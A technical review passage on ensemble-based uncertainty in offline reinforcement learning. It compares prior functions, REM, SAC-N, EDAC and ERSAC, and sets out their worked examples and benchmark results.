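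Diaz-Bone and colleagues replaced these priors with random sums of cosine waves. A setting called the length scale controls how quickly the waves vary, and so how far from the data the members begin to disagree. They compared the ensembles on eight standard regression datasets, creating a gap in each by holding out the middle third of the data along one input. The table gives averages over the eight datasets. "Detection" is the chance that a badly predicted point from the gap shows more disagreement than a familiar point; guessing would score 0.5. The last column is the correlation between disagreement and the size of the error.

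| Ensemble | Detection | Correlation with error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled data, no prior | 0.734 | 0.304 |
| Random-network priors | 0.749 | 0.177 |
| Wave priors, length scale 0.5 | 0.802 | 0.191 |
| Wave priors, length scale 0.25 | 0.844 | 0.176 |

The wave priors were best at identifying unfamiliar points, but the ensemble without priors was best at ranking errors. A prior function can make members disagree wherever data are missing, even where their mean is right. This disagreement is more useful for exploration than for offline learning. On an artificial task, the wave priors ranked errors better, with a correlation of 0.68 compared with 0.41 for the ensemble without priors. But the true function in that task came from the same family of smooth random functions that the priors imitate, and a designer rarely knows that much about the true values in a real task.

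Vashishtha's regression test also shows how much disagreement depends on the prior. The training points formed a ring around an empty hole. An uncertainty score based on disagreement was 8 times as high in the hole as on the ring for networks trained with invented data, 4.8 times for an ordinary ensemble, and 3.8 times for an ensemble with prior functions. But the invented points covered the hole with widely scattered random targets, so the first networks' high score there largely reflects how Vashishtha chose the invented data.

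In value learning, a prior function has another side effect. Diaz-Bone and colleagues rearranged the Bellman update to show what the trainable network f has to learn from. If g is the prior function, the network effectively receives the reward

r + γ g(s′, a′) − g(s, a)

Suppose the true reward is 0, the prior function is 3 at the current step and −4 at the next, and γ is 0.9. The trainable network then learns from a reward of 0.9 × (−4) − 3 = −6.6. A perfect fit would cancel the prior again, but any fitting error can spread to earlier states. Their algorithm therefore trains one network to learn the ordinary value, another to cancel the prior, and a third to carry the remaining disagreement back to earlier states. For a fixed policy on a simulated cart and pole, this made disagreement track both unfamiliar states and value errors better than the standard update did. On a simulated cheetah,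 the improvement appeared only for length scales of 2.5 or more.

The best length scale for exploration also varied, from 1 in a maze to 7.5 in the cheetah task. Diaz-Bone and colleagues chose it for each task by comparing how well agents explored with different settings, which again requires access to the environment.

Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026), in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, keep the random functions separate from the real rewards. They draw a random function f_i and invent the rewards f_i(s, a) − γ f_i(s′, a′). Successive terms cancel along the agent's path, so the total discounted reward is exactly f_i(s, a). A network learns to predict this total from the transitions the agent has seen. Because f_i is known everywhere, the agent can compute the network's error even for actions it has never taken, and it uses the largest error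 across the ensemble as a bonus for exploring. The method beat bootstrapped DQN on several classic exploration tasks. It measures errors on an invented task, though, and the errors in the agent's actual value estimates may be larger or smaller.

### Other ways to keep members different

Some recent methods build differences into the networks or their data. *UACER* (2025) trains critics on a common target but gives them random starting weights and randomly chosen activation functions, the nonlinear functions inside a network. *Sat-EnQ* (2025) uses deliberately small networks, each with its own store of experience. In its experiments on small tasks, the members' value functions stayed distinct throughout training, but it does not prove that they always will.

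A more direct approach is to reward disagreement during training. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) adds a term that pushes the critics' mean estimates apart, while EDAC, an offline method, pushes their gradients apart. Such terms can keep the critics from becoming identical, but how much the critics disagree then depends partly on how strongly the designer weights these terms.

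Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) found in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* that members of a diverse ensemble that share their data can perform significantly worse than an agent trained alone. They attribute this to how little of the data each member generates itself. With 10 heads taking turns, as in bootstrapped DQN, each head controls only about a tenth of the episodes and must also learn from the other heads' episodes, where the behaviour may differ greatly from its own. Neither using a smaller ensemble nor storing more experience reliably solved the problem without losing some of the ensemble's benefits.

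## Random ensemble mixtures train members to agree

Bootstrapped DQN lets its heads differ by giving them separate targets. Random ensemble mixture (REM) instead trains random averages of the heads, which pushes them to agree. Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi designed REM to make offline learning more robust, not to measure uncertainty (*An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). They took the idea from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it does not rely too heavily on any one of them.

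"An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning" compares REM with Ensemble-DQN, an offline relative of bootstrapped DQN. Ensemble-DQN's heads start from different random weights and train on the same batches in the same order, but each has its own Bellman target. The agent chooses actions using the mean of the heads' value estimates.

### One update with three heads

For each small batch of transitions, REM draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each of its K heads. Dividing these numbers by their sum gives weights α_1 to α_K, which add up to one. The algorithm then trains the weighted average of the heads as if it were a single critic. For one transition, the error is

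Δ = sum over k of α_k Q_k(s, a) − [r + γ max over a′ of (sum over k of α_k Q′_k(s′, a′))]

where Q′_k is an older copy of head k. The same weights appear on both sides. The loss is the average of ℓ(Δ) over transitions and random weights, where ℓ is half the squared error for small errors and grows linearly for large ones. When the agent acts, it uses the plain average of the heads.

Take the robot's record of walking from the corridor to the ledge, with a reward of 0 and γ = 0.9. Three heads might give these estimates:

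| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random number | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.45 | |
| Weight | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | |
| Ledge, stop | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ledge, jump | −2 | 4 | 6 | 3.4 |
| Corridor, walk | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.3 |

The mixture's estimate is highest for jumping, so its target for walking is 0.9 × 3.4 = 3.06. Its current estimate for walking is 2.3, which is 0.76 below the target. Training raises each head's estimate in proportion to that head's weight. If the heads could move independently, a step size of 0.5 would add 0.076 to head 1, 0.19 to head 2 and 0.114 to head 3.

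In Ensemble-DQN, the three heads would have separate targets of 0.9, 3.6 and 5.4. Head 1's estimate would move down, because only that head gives jumping a lower value than stopping. REM instead moves this estimate up with the others.

### When the heads must agree

One draw of weights constrains only one average of the heads, but the next batch brings a different average. Agarwal and colleagues proved (their Proposition 1) that all heads represent the same function when the loss is at its global minimum, under two assumptions:

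- The random weights can take every possible combination.
- Only a finite number of different value functions minimize the ordinary DQN loss.

The proof is by contradiction. At the global minimum, every mixture of the heads also minimizes the DQN loss. If two heads differed, mixing them in different proportions would give infinitely many minimizers, which the second assumption rules out.

The function that the heads share is the optimal value function if we also assume that the network can represent it and that "optimal" refers to the decision problem the dataset describes. The result therefore does not guarantee correct values for actions missing from the dataset.

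The assumption of finitely many solutions is also doubtful when actions are missing. Suppose three heads value the jump at 8, 10 and 12, and walking in the corridor at 7.2, 9 and 10.8. Each head matches its own target exactly, and so does every mixture, so the error on this transition is zero even though the heads disagree. Infinitely many other sets of values would also give zero error.

The heads in the table could not settle in the same way, because head 1 gives stopping the highest value and the others give jumping the highest value. If each head's estimate for walking matched its own target, the estimates would be 0.9, 3.6 and 5.4. The mixture's estimate would then be 3.6, but its target would still be 3.06. In this example, REM's loss makes the heads agree on the best action but does not determine that action's value.

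REM's loss has no term that lowers an estimate when the heads differ, and the agent uses their mean, which hides their spread. Training tends to make the heads agree, whether or not their estimates are right.

### Results on 60 Atari games

To test REM, Agarwal and colleagues trained five DQN agents on each of 60 Atari games and stored all 50 million transitions from each agent's training. These transitions range from a beginner's play to a fully trained agent's. REM used 200 heads that shared every layer except the last.

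The main comparison method, QR-DQN, had the same architecture but used the 200 outputs to describe the distribution of possible returns. Averaged Ensemble-DQN trained each head towards a target computed from the heads' average. A score of 0 matches the performance of a random agent, and 100 percent matches that of a fully trained DQN agent that could play the game while learning. The last column gives the number of games on which the offline agent outscored that DQN agent after extended training.

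| Offline agent | Median, standard training | Median, five times as many updates | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, original optimizer | 74.4% | 83.4% | 17 |
| DQN, Adam optimizer | 104.6% | 111.9% | 41 |
| Ensemble-DQN | 92.5% | 111.0% | 39 |
| Averaged Ensemble-DQN | 88.6% | 112.1% | 43 |
| QR-DQN | 115.0% | 118.9% | 45 |
| REM | 103.7% | 123.8% | 49 |

REM ranked first only after extended training. Much of its advantage over the original DQN came from Adam, a different method of adjusting the network's weights, which alone raised DQN's median score by 28.5 points. Adding an ordinary ensemble to DQN with Adam gave almost no further improvement.

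The random weights seemed to help, since REM scored 11.7 points more than Averaged Ensemble-DQN. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the noise acts as a regularizer, like dropout. In a test on six games, REM also learned faster and scored higher with separate networks than with heads on a shared trunk. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the separate networks' more varied estimates, so REM may benefit from the differences that its loss tends to remove. But these experiments did not measure how closely the heads agreed.

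The scores also somewhat overstate the offline agents' performance. Agarwal and colleagues ran each agent in the game at regular intervals and reported its best result, although performance began to fall after enough updates.

### How much the data matter

Agarwal and colleagues repeated the test on five games with random subsets of the recordings. With 10 percent of the data, about 5 million transitions, REM still roughly matched the fully trained DQN agent on most games. With 1 percent, its performance collapsed. In another test, they kept only the first 20 million frames of each agent's training, when the agent still played badly. REM beat the best policy in those recordings on most games.

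The variety of the data seems to matter more than the quantity. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) trained REM on nine Atari games with 10 million transitions each, twice as many as in the 10 percent test, but all from one partly trained agent with some random actions added. REM, DQN and QR-DQN all performed poorly. A method that excluded actions the recorded agent was unlikely to take did best on every game, though it mostly only matched how that agent played without the added random actions. The comparison with Agarwal and colleagues' test is not exact, because Fujimoto and colleagues used different games and trained for far fewer updates.

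*A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) supports this with a broader experiment, which tested nine algorithms on 150 datasets from six simple environments. It measured coverage by counting the different state-action pairs in each dataset. DQN, QR-DQN and REM needed high coverage to find a good policy. Algorithms that kept the policy close to the recorded behaviour also did well with low coverage if that behaviour was good.

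In *DR3*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) compared REM with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers value estimates for actions outside the data. They used 17 Atari games and averaged scores over all of training, so a late decline lowered an algorithm's average. They also tested both methods with DR3, a regularizer that keeps a network's internal features for consecutive state-action pairs from becoming too similar.

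| Part of the recordings | REM | CQL | REM with DR3 | CQL with DR3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, random sample | 4.0 | 43.7 | 16.5 | 56.9 |
| 5%, random sample | 25.9 | 78.1 | 60.2 | 105.7 |
| First 10% | 53.3 | 59.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |

With little data, REM performed far worse than CQL. On the largest dataset the gap was small, and with DR3, REM did better, so lowering the estimates of unseen actions was not essential there. DR3's effect also suggests that some of REM's problems came from its features. Kumar and colleagues found that features could become too similar when Bellman targets used actions missing from the dataset, even while the average value estimate stayed stable. Adding more heads to the same trunk would not obviously prevent this.

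### Why REM failed on D4RL

REM did much worse when An and colleagues adapted it to continuous control. They used REM's loss in SAC, tried ensembles of 2 to 1,000 critics, and reported the best result. REM averaged 6.2 on 18 D4RL tasks (six datasets for each of three simulated robots), compared with 16.2 for ordinary SAC and 49.9 for a policy trained to copy the recorded actions.

Narrow data explain part of this. On the six datasets that contain an agent's learning history, REM averaged about 16, compared with 1.4 on the other twelve. But it still scored low on the "full-replay" datasets, with 27.8 on HalfCheetah, 19.7 on Hopper and −0.2 on Walker2d. Its HalfCheetah and Hopper scores also varied widely between runs. These datasets contain the final stored experience of an agent trained to expert level, which makes them the closest D4RL equivalent of the Atari recordings, although each has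 only a million transitions.

The lack of a penalty is probably a larger part of the explanation. SAC-N, which replaces the random mixture with the smallest estimate in the ensemble, averaged 84.5 on the same 18 tasks. An and colleagues built both methods on SAC and tuned the number of critics for both, so ensemble size cannot explain the gap. The comparison does not completely isolate the penalty, because REM trains a mixture of critics while SAC-N trains each critic separately.

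Ordinary SAC, which applies a weak penalty by using the smaller of two estimates, was less reliable. It beat REM on all three full-replay datasets, averaging 51.9 to REM's 15.8, but lost on all three medium-replay datasets, averaging 2.6 to REM's 15.5.

Experiments outside D4RL show that a penalty can help or hurt. In *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) compared several Bellman targets on a simulated four-legged robot that could collect new data. A randomly weighted target, as in REM, performed about as well as a plain average and led to overestimates. The smaller estimate from a random pair of critics worked better. However, in a preliminary test on five Atari games, Agarwal and colleagues found that random mixtures did much better than the minimum. This may be because their recordings covered the games so well that the minimum mostly lowered estimates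 that were already sound.

The type of action may matter too. An Atari agent compares at most 18 actions, whereas an actor in continuous control can search a range of motor settings for the one its critics overestimate most. Chen and colleagues point out that offline training hurts DQN only slightly when there are few possible actions, but causes much larger errors in continuous control.

Still, REM's failure on recordings from a single Atari agent shows that having few actions is not enough for REM to succeed. Continuous actions do not always cause failure either. Agarwal and colleagues trained TD3, an algorithm that uses the smaller of two critics' estimates, on another agent's full learning history in three robot tasks, and it clearly outperformed that agent. They did not test REM on those tasks. None of these studies isolated the effect of action type, which researchers could do by training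 REM twice on the same robot recordings, once with continuous motor settings and once with a short list of allowed settings.

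## How SAC-N and EDAC penalize disagreement

SAC-N and EDAC use the smallest estimate in the ensemble, so unlike REM, they lower an action's estimated value when the critics disagree. The more the critics disagree, the further the smallest estimate lies below their mean, and the less attractive the action becomes. An and colleagues introduced both methods, SAC-N as a minimal change to an existing algorithm and EDAC to get the same effect with fewer critics.

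### From two critics to N

Taking the minimum of several critics' estimates was first used in agents that collect their own data. TD3 and SAC put the smaller of two critics' estimates in the Bellman target to counter overestimation. In *Adaptive Ensemble Q-learning*, Wang, Lin and Zhang (2023) studied how many critics the minimum should include. Their agent takes the smallest of M estimates for each action, then picks the action with the highest minimum. Taking the minimum lowers the target, while picking the highest-valued action raises it. In one numerical example, the target was too high on average with fewer than four critics and too low with more than nine. The best M also shifted during training as the critics' errors changed, so their algorithm adjusts M to keep the average error near zero.

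For an offline agent, underestimating a value is usually safer than overestimating it. Earlier offline algorithms had used the minimum of two critics' estimates alongside other safeguards. To test the minimum alone, An and colleagues raised the number of critics in SAC from two to N and added nothing else.

SAC's policy chooses actions at random from a learned distribution, and the algorithm gives it a bonus for staying random. For each recorded transition (s, a, r, s′), SAC-N draws an action a′ from the policy and computes the target

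y = r + γ [min over j of Q′_j(s′, a′) − β log π(a′|s′)]

where Q′_j is a slowly updated copy of critic j, and the term with β is the bonus for randomness. Every critic trains towards this one target, a choice that later work disputes. The policy learns to maximize the average, over recorded states and its own actions, of

min over j of Q_j(s, a) − β log π(a|s)

Taking the minimum in the target keeps a doubtful value from spreading to earlier states, and taking it in the policy's objective steers the policy away from actions on which the critics disagree.

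On the ledge, the five critics' estimates were −2, 1, 4, 7 and 10 for jumping, and 0.9 to 1.1 for stopping. The smallest estimate is −2 for jumping and 0.9 for stopping, so the policy learns to stop. Without the bonus for randomness, the target for walking in the corridor is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, close to the true value of 0.9. Using only two critics would have been less reliable, because three of the ten possible pairs have a minimum of 4 or more for jumping, which is above every estimate for stopping.

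### Why the minimum acts as a lower confidence bound

Suppose the critics' estimates for an action are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. Each estimate can then be written as m + σz_j, where z_j is a draw from the standard normal distribution. The critic with the smallest z_j also has the smallest estimate. By symmetry, the smallest of N standard normal draws lies as far below zero on average as the largest lies above it. If c_N is that distance, then

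expected minimum = m − c_N × σ

To find c_N, place the N draws on a scale from 0 to 1 according to the share of the distribution below each one. They divide the scale into N + 1 parts of equal average length, so the largest draw is at N/(N + 1) on average. Converting this position back into standard deviations gives a rough value of c_N, but one that is slightly too low because the conversion is not linear. An and colleagues use a corrected formula by the statistician J. P. Royston:

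c_N ≈ Φ⁻¹((N − π/8) / (N − π/4 + 1))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the conversion from a share to a number of standard deviations, and π is the number 3.14…, not the policy.

| Critics (N) | Standard deviations subtracted (c_N) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 1.56 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 500 | 3.03 |

The formula is least accurate for two critics, where the exact value is 0.56.

SAC-N's number of critics therefore sets how many standard deviations it subtracts, but this multiple grows slowly. Going from 10 critics to 500 does not quite double it, and subtracting five standard deviations would take about two million critics. A designer can also choose the multiple directly. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train only two critics and subtract from their mean β times their standard deviation. For two numbers, the standard deviation is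 half their difference, so with β = 1, the value used in all the paper's tests, the result is the smaller estimate. For estimates of 48 and 52, it is 50 − 2 = 48. The multiple is 1 rather than 0.56 because the standard deviation of two draws is, on average, only 0.56 times that of the distribution they come from.

The penalty can be too small because σ does not measure the critics' shared error. In the earlier example of correlated critics, σ was about 10, while the mean typically missed the true value by about 28. Using the minimum of 10 such critics would subtract about 16 from the mean, and using the minimum of 500 would subtract about 30. The designer cannot tell from the estimates which of these penalties is large enough.

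### Random actions show more spread

An and colleagues checked that the penalty falls on unfamiliar actions. They trained SAC-N with 10 critics on HalfCheetah's medium dataset. In the recorded states, they compared actions from the policy that had collected the data with actions drawn uniformly at random. Throughout training, the gap between the critics' mean and minimum estimates was much larger for the random actions. The standard deviation of the estimates was also larger, and it rose and fell with the gap, as the formula predicts. Adding critics widened the difference in penalty between random and familiar actions.

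This test shows that disagreement responds to unfamiliarity, but not that it tracks error, because nobody compared the estimates with true values. Random actions are also an easy case. Training moves a policy toward actions with high estimates, which are often close to the recorded ones. An overestimate there would do more harm than one at a random motor setting that the policy would never select.

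The size of the disagreement also depends on how the ensemble is trained. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2022), in *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL*, found that the standard deviation stabilized for dataset actions but kept growing for random actions for a very long time. When they raised the number of transitions per training step from 256 to 10,000 and adjusted the learning rate, the ratio of the random-action to the dataset-action standard deviation grew much faster. With the usual small batches, SAC-N could reach the same ratio, but much later in a run of 10 million steps.

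Epistemic uncertainty should depend on the amount of data, and the dataset was the same throughout. The true errors at random actions may also have grown, but the experiment did not measure them. Without that measurement, a standard deviation of 10 after one million steps and one of 20 after five million cannot both be read as the size of the error.

### Directions in which the critics agree

SAC-N sometimes needs a very large ensemble. An and colleagues used 500 critics on Hopper's medium dataset. To find out why, they compared the critics' gradients with respect to the action. A critic's gradient lists how fast its value estimate changes as each motor setting changes slightly. Policies performed much worse when these gradients pointed in similar directions.

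To see why, suppose all critics agree on the value of a recorded action a. Move a short distance k away from it in direction w. Critic j's estimate changes by about k times its slope in that direction, ⟨w, g_j⟩, where g_j is its gradient. The agreed value at a adds nothing to the variance, so

variance of Q_j(s, a + kw) ≈ k² × variance of ⟨w, g_j⟩

If the critics have the same slope in some direction, they continue to agree as the policy moves that way, so taking their minimum adds no penalty.

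An and colleagues put a bound on this variance. They scale every gradient to length 1 and measure how closely two gradients align by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite directions. Suppose the least aligned pair has a similarity of 1 − ε. Then there is at least one direction in which

variance ≤ k² × ε × (N − 1) / (N × d)

where d is the number of motor settings. The proof first shows that the variances in d perpendicular directions add up to 1 minus the squared length of the average gradient. When all gradients are closely aligned, their average has a length near 1, so this total is at most ε(N − 1)/N. The smallest of the d variances cannot exceed their average, which gives the bound. For ten critics, two motors and a lowest similarity of 0.98, the standard deviation one unit away is at most 0.095 in that direction.

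For an example robot with two motors, the table compares three sets of four critics that agree at the recorded action. Each pair of numbers gives a critic's slopes for motor 1 and motor 2.

| | Aligned | Spread out | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic 1 | (0.8, 0.6) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Critic 2 | (0.8, 0.6) | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Critic 3 | (0.8, −0.6) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Critic 4 | (0.8, −0.6) | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) |
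| Standard deviation, one unit along motor 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Standard deviation, one unit along motor 2 | 0.6 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Diversity loss | 2.08 | −1.33 | −1.33 |

All four aligned critics predict a gain of 0.8 from raising motor 1 by one unit, so the policy will raise it. This is the only direction in which the ensemble has no spread.

### How EDAC spreads the gradients

EDAC, short for ensemble-diversified actor-critic, adds a term to the critics' training that pushes their gradients apart. This diversity loss is

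(1 / (N − 1)) × sum over all pairs i ≠ j of the cosine similarity of g_i and g_j

averaged over recorded states and actions. The sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of recorded transitions.
2. Compute SAC-N's target, with the minimum over all critics, and give it to each of them.
3. Update each critic to reduce its squared error plus η times the diversity loss.
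4. Update the policy to raise the smallest estimate plus the bonus for randomness.
5. Move the slow copies of the critics a little towards the current ones.

With η = 0, EDAC is the same as SAC-N. The diversity loss sums over every pair of critics, but that sum depends only on the length of the critics' combined gradient, so the computation required grows in proportion to N.

An and colleagues wanted to raise the variance in the direction where it is smallest, but this took too much computation, so they raise the total variance instead. They argue that a large enough total spreads the gradients evenly in all directions, but the table has a counterexample. The opposed critics reach the same diversity loss as the spread-out ones, the lowest possible for four critics, and still agree completely along motor 2. Random starting weights make such an arrangement unlikely in a large ensemble, but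 the loss does not rule it out.

The number of critics also limits how they can disagree, because the gradients of N critics can differ in at most N − 1 independent directions. The robotic hand in Adroit, another set of D4RL tasks, has 24 joints, so an ensemble needs at least 25 critics to have some spread in every direction close to a recorded action. An and colleagues used 20 critics on two of those tasks.

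### Scores, ensemble sizes and cost

An and colleagues trained each method for three million steps on the 18 D4RL tasks that use the three walking and running robots, and averaged the results of four runs.

| Method | Average D4RL score |
|---|---|
| EDAC | 85.2 |
| SAC-N | 84.5 |
| CQL | 73.7 |
| Copying the recorded actions | 49.9 |
| SAC (two critics) | 16.2 |

Increasing the number of critics from two to N accounts for nearly all of the improvement over SAC, and the diversity loss adds less than one point. EDAC's main advantage is its smaller ensemble. On Hopper, SAC-N used 200 to 500 critics, while EDAC could reach the same scores with fewer than 50. On HalfCheetah, both methods used 10. On the replay datasets, which contain much more varied behaviour, SAC-N worked well with five critics or fewer.

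Extra critics did not help every algorithm. When An and colleagues gave CQL 100 critics instead of two, its score on Hopper's medium dataset fell from 61.9 to 43.7. CQL already lowers the estimated values of unseen actions, and taking the minimum over 100 critics may have lowered them too far.

Results were weaker on the Adroit tasks, in which a hand has to turn a pen, swing a hammer, open a door or move a ball. The "human" datasets hold only 25 demonstrations each, and the "cloned" ones mix demonstrations with the behaviour of a policy trained to copy them. On the human pen data, SAC-N scored 9.5, below the 25.8 of simple copying, while EDAC scored 52.1. On the cloned pen data, SAC-N scored 64.1 and EDAC 68.2. On the other six datasets, SAC-N never exceeded 0.3, and EDAC exceeded 1 only on the two door datasets, where it scored about 10. EDAC also needed diversity weights of 200 to 1,000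 on all but one of the Adroit datasets, compared with at most 5 for the walking robots.

SAC-N and EDAC required moderate computation. On Hopper's medium dataset, 1,000 training steps took 21.4 seconds with SAC, 30.8 with EDAC, 38.2 with CQL and 44.1 with SAC-N, which used 500 critics. SAC-N also needed 5.1 gigabytes of memory, compared with 1.8 for EDAC. But EDAC needs more steps, and Nikulin and colleagues found that it reached its published score no faster than SAC-N, which needed up to nine hours on some datasets. Their version of SAC-N, with large batches, no diversity loss and at most 50 critics, was three to four times faster on average. It matched EDAC's average score of 93.4 on nine of the tasks.

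### What forced diversity measures

If every critic learned the true value function perfectly, they would all have the same gradient at each action, and EDAC's diversity loss would be at its highest.

Suppose that raising motor 1 by half a unit increases the true value by 0.5. Four accurate critics would all predict this gain. The four spread-out critics in the table predict changes of 0.5, −0.5, 0 and 0. Their smallest estimate falls by 0.5, so the policy stays at the recorded action. These critics would give the same estimates if the move lowered the true value by 0.5. Their disagreement reflects only the distance from the recorded action.

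This is an extreme case, because EDAC also trains its critics to match their targets. Where the dataset contains several different actions in similar states, the targets for those actions largely determine the critics' slopes, so critics with widely different gradients would fit them badly. Where it contains only one action, the diversity loss can tilt the critics in any direction. The resulting disagreement depends on how well the data cover an action, not on how wrong the estimate is.

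An and colleagues have some evidence that the penalty allows some actions outside the data. On the medium datasets, policies trained with SAC-N and EDAC chose actions at a wider range of distances from the recorded ones than CQL's policies did. The contrast in disagreement between familiar and unfamiliar actions mattered more than the overall level. An and colleagues also tried a cruder method that directly rewarded variance in the estimates at recorded actions. On Walker2d's expert dataset, with this method's strongest setting, the standard deviation of the estimates was 10.6 for familiar actions and 15.1 for random ones, and the policy failed. With EDAC, the standard deviations were 1.2 and 10.5, and the policy performed well.

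A test on Hopper shows how much depends on the designer's choice of η. All of these runs used 50 critics.

| Hopper dataset | η = 0 | η = 1 | η = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.3 | 6.7 | 1.9 |
| Medium | 7.3 | 101.6 | 75.5 |
| Medium-replay | 100.9 | 101.0 | 20.6 |
| Full-replay | 105.6 | 105.4 | 106.3 |
| Medium-expert | 46.9 | 110.7 | 109.8 |
| Expert | 2.3 | 110.1 | 109.9 |

On the expert data, adding the diversity loss turned a failing policy into an excellent one, and increasing its weight fivefold made no difference. On the random data, any weight above zero made the policy worse. An and colleagues explain that a larger weight, η, pushes the policy toward recorded actions, which is harmful when those actions are poor. A penalty on distance from the data would produce the same pattern. If disagreement tracked the error of each estimate, the best weight should depend less on whether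 the recorded actions were good.

The table shows that 50 critics trained with η = 0 disagreed far too little on the expert and medium data, where the scores were 2.3 and 7.3. Either the critics shared most of their errors, or a penalty of about 2.25 times their disagreement was too small to cover those errors. SAC-N's success with 500 critics suggests that there was some useful disagreement, but that it needed a larger multiple.

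### Where the two methods stand now

Later comparisons found both methods strong on some tasks and unreliable on others. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, rewrote ten offline algorithms in a common style and ran them on 15 of the 18 tasks, leaving out the full-replay datasets. SAC-N averaged 69.9 and EDAC 61.7, whereas An and colleagues' own scores for the same 15 tasks average 82.5 and 82.9. Most of the drop came from the expert datasets:

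| Expert dataset | Copying | SAC-N, 2021 | SAC-N, 2025 | EDAC, 2021 | EDAC, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 93.0 | 105.2 | 98.8 | 106.8 | 2.3 |
| Hopper | 109.5 | 110.3 | 93.8 | 110.1 | 4.9 |
| Walker2d | 108.5 | 107.4 | 3.2 | 115.1 | 79.0 |

These datasets record nearly the same behaviour repeatedly, so almost every other action is unfamiliar. Copying the expert was safer here, even though this is where a detector of unreliable estimates should be most useful. The settings probably explain much of the difference, since changing η alone moved Hopper's expert score from 2.3 to 110.1 in An and colleagues' test. But an offline user would have no simulator to find the right setting.

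Jackson and colleagues designed a second test around this problem. For each algorithm, they drew settings at random from a fixed range, trained 20 policies, and simulated a user who can try eight of them for a limited number of episodes before choosing one. SAC-N's range was 5 to 200 critics, and EDAC's was 10 to 50 critics with a diversity weight between 0 and 1,000. No algorithm did well on all nine datasets. The researchers recommend two other algorithms as baselines, ReBRAC and implicit Q-learning (IQL), neither of which relies on a large ensemble to detect bad estimates. ReBRAC takes the minimum of two critics and adds a penalty for deviating from the recorded actions. IQL never evaluates an unrecorded action during training.

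EDAC still looks good when researchers quote its published scores. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) lists nine-task averages of 92.9 for EDAC, 89.7 for ReBRAC, 83.5 for SAC-N and 81.6 for IQL. SAC-N's average is low mostly because of a score of 40.8 on Hopper's medium dataset, where An and colleagues had reported 100.3. Jackson and colleagues got 75.2 on the same data, with large differences between runs.

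Upadhyay's own IQL-based method subtracts κ times the ensemble's standard deviation from the value of the next state. In a test with a single run per setting, the method with κ = 1 scored 77.4 on Walker2d's medium dataset and 13.7 on Hopper's medium-replay dataset, compared with 82.5 and 58.1 without the penalty. Upadhyay concludes that no single κ suits every task and sets it separately for each, using zero for the Hopper replay data. A fixed multiple would work everywhere only if the ratio between disagreement and error stayed about the same from task to task.

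Researchers still use both methods. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Controls* (2026) includes SAC-N among its algorithms, and *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* compares EDAC with an ensemble whose members share most of their weights to reduce computation. Zheng (2025), in *SALE-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Q-Networks*, combines EDAC's diversity loss with a term that pulls the policy towards the recorded actions. The pull is strong early in training and weakens as the critics become more accurate, so the policy does not have to rely on disagreement when the estimates are least accurate.

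### ERSAC replaces the minimum with a set

SAC-N takes the minimum across its critics separately for each action, which can make it more pessimistic than any single critic. Suppose two critics evaluate two routes. One values the left route at 10 and the right at 0, and the other does the reverse. A policy that picks a route by coin flip is worth 5 according to either critic. SAC-N takes the smaller estimate for each route, which is 0 for both, so it values the policy at 0.

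Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, generalize the minimum to avoid this. Their method, ERSAC, treats the values of all actions in a state as one list q. It builds a set U(s′) of plausible lists from the critics' estimates and uses the list that is worst for the current policy:

y = r + γ [min over q in U(s′) of (sum over a′ of π(a′|s′) q(a′)) + bonus for randomness]

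The method requires a finite number of actions. The shape of the set determines how cautious it is:

- A box allows every combination of values between the critics' lowest and highest estimates for each action. Chenreddy and Delage prove that this choice reproduces SAC-N.
- A convex hull allows only the critics' own lists and weighted averages of them. The result is the lowest value that any one critic assigns to the policy as a whole, which is 5 in the example.
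- An ellipsoid follows the mean and covariance of the critics' lists. The result is the mean value of the policy minus a multiple of the critics' standard deviation for that value. In the example, the critics agree that the policy is worth 5, so nothing is subtracted.

The box and the hull give the same result if the policy always takes the same action, but they can differ if it mixes several actions, as SAC's policies do.

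The ellipsoid covers 90 percent of the critics, so a few extreme ones do not determine its size. Chenreddy and Delage tested the sets on data from cautious, neutral and risk-seeking policies. In the table, returns are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and a reference policy scores 100.

| Task | Data | SAC-N (box) | Convex hull | Ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 10 transitions per state | 47 | 58 | 60 |
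| RiverSwim | 1,000 transitions per state | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| CartPole | 1,000 transitions | 76 | 74 | 79 |
| CartPole | 100,000 transitions | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| LunarLander | 1,000 transitions | 69 | 74 | 97 |
| LunarLander | 100,000 transitions | 98 | 100 | 104 |

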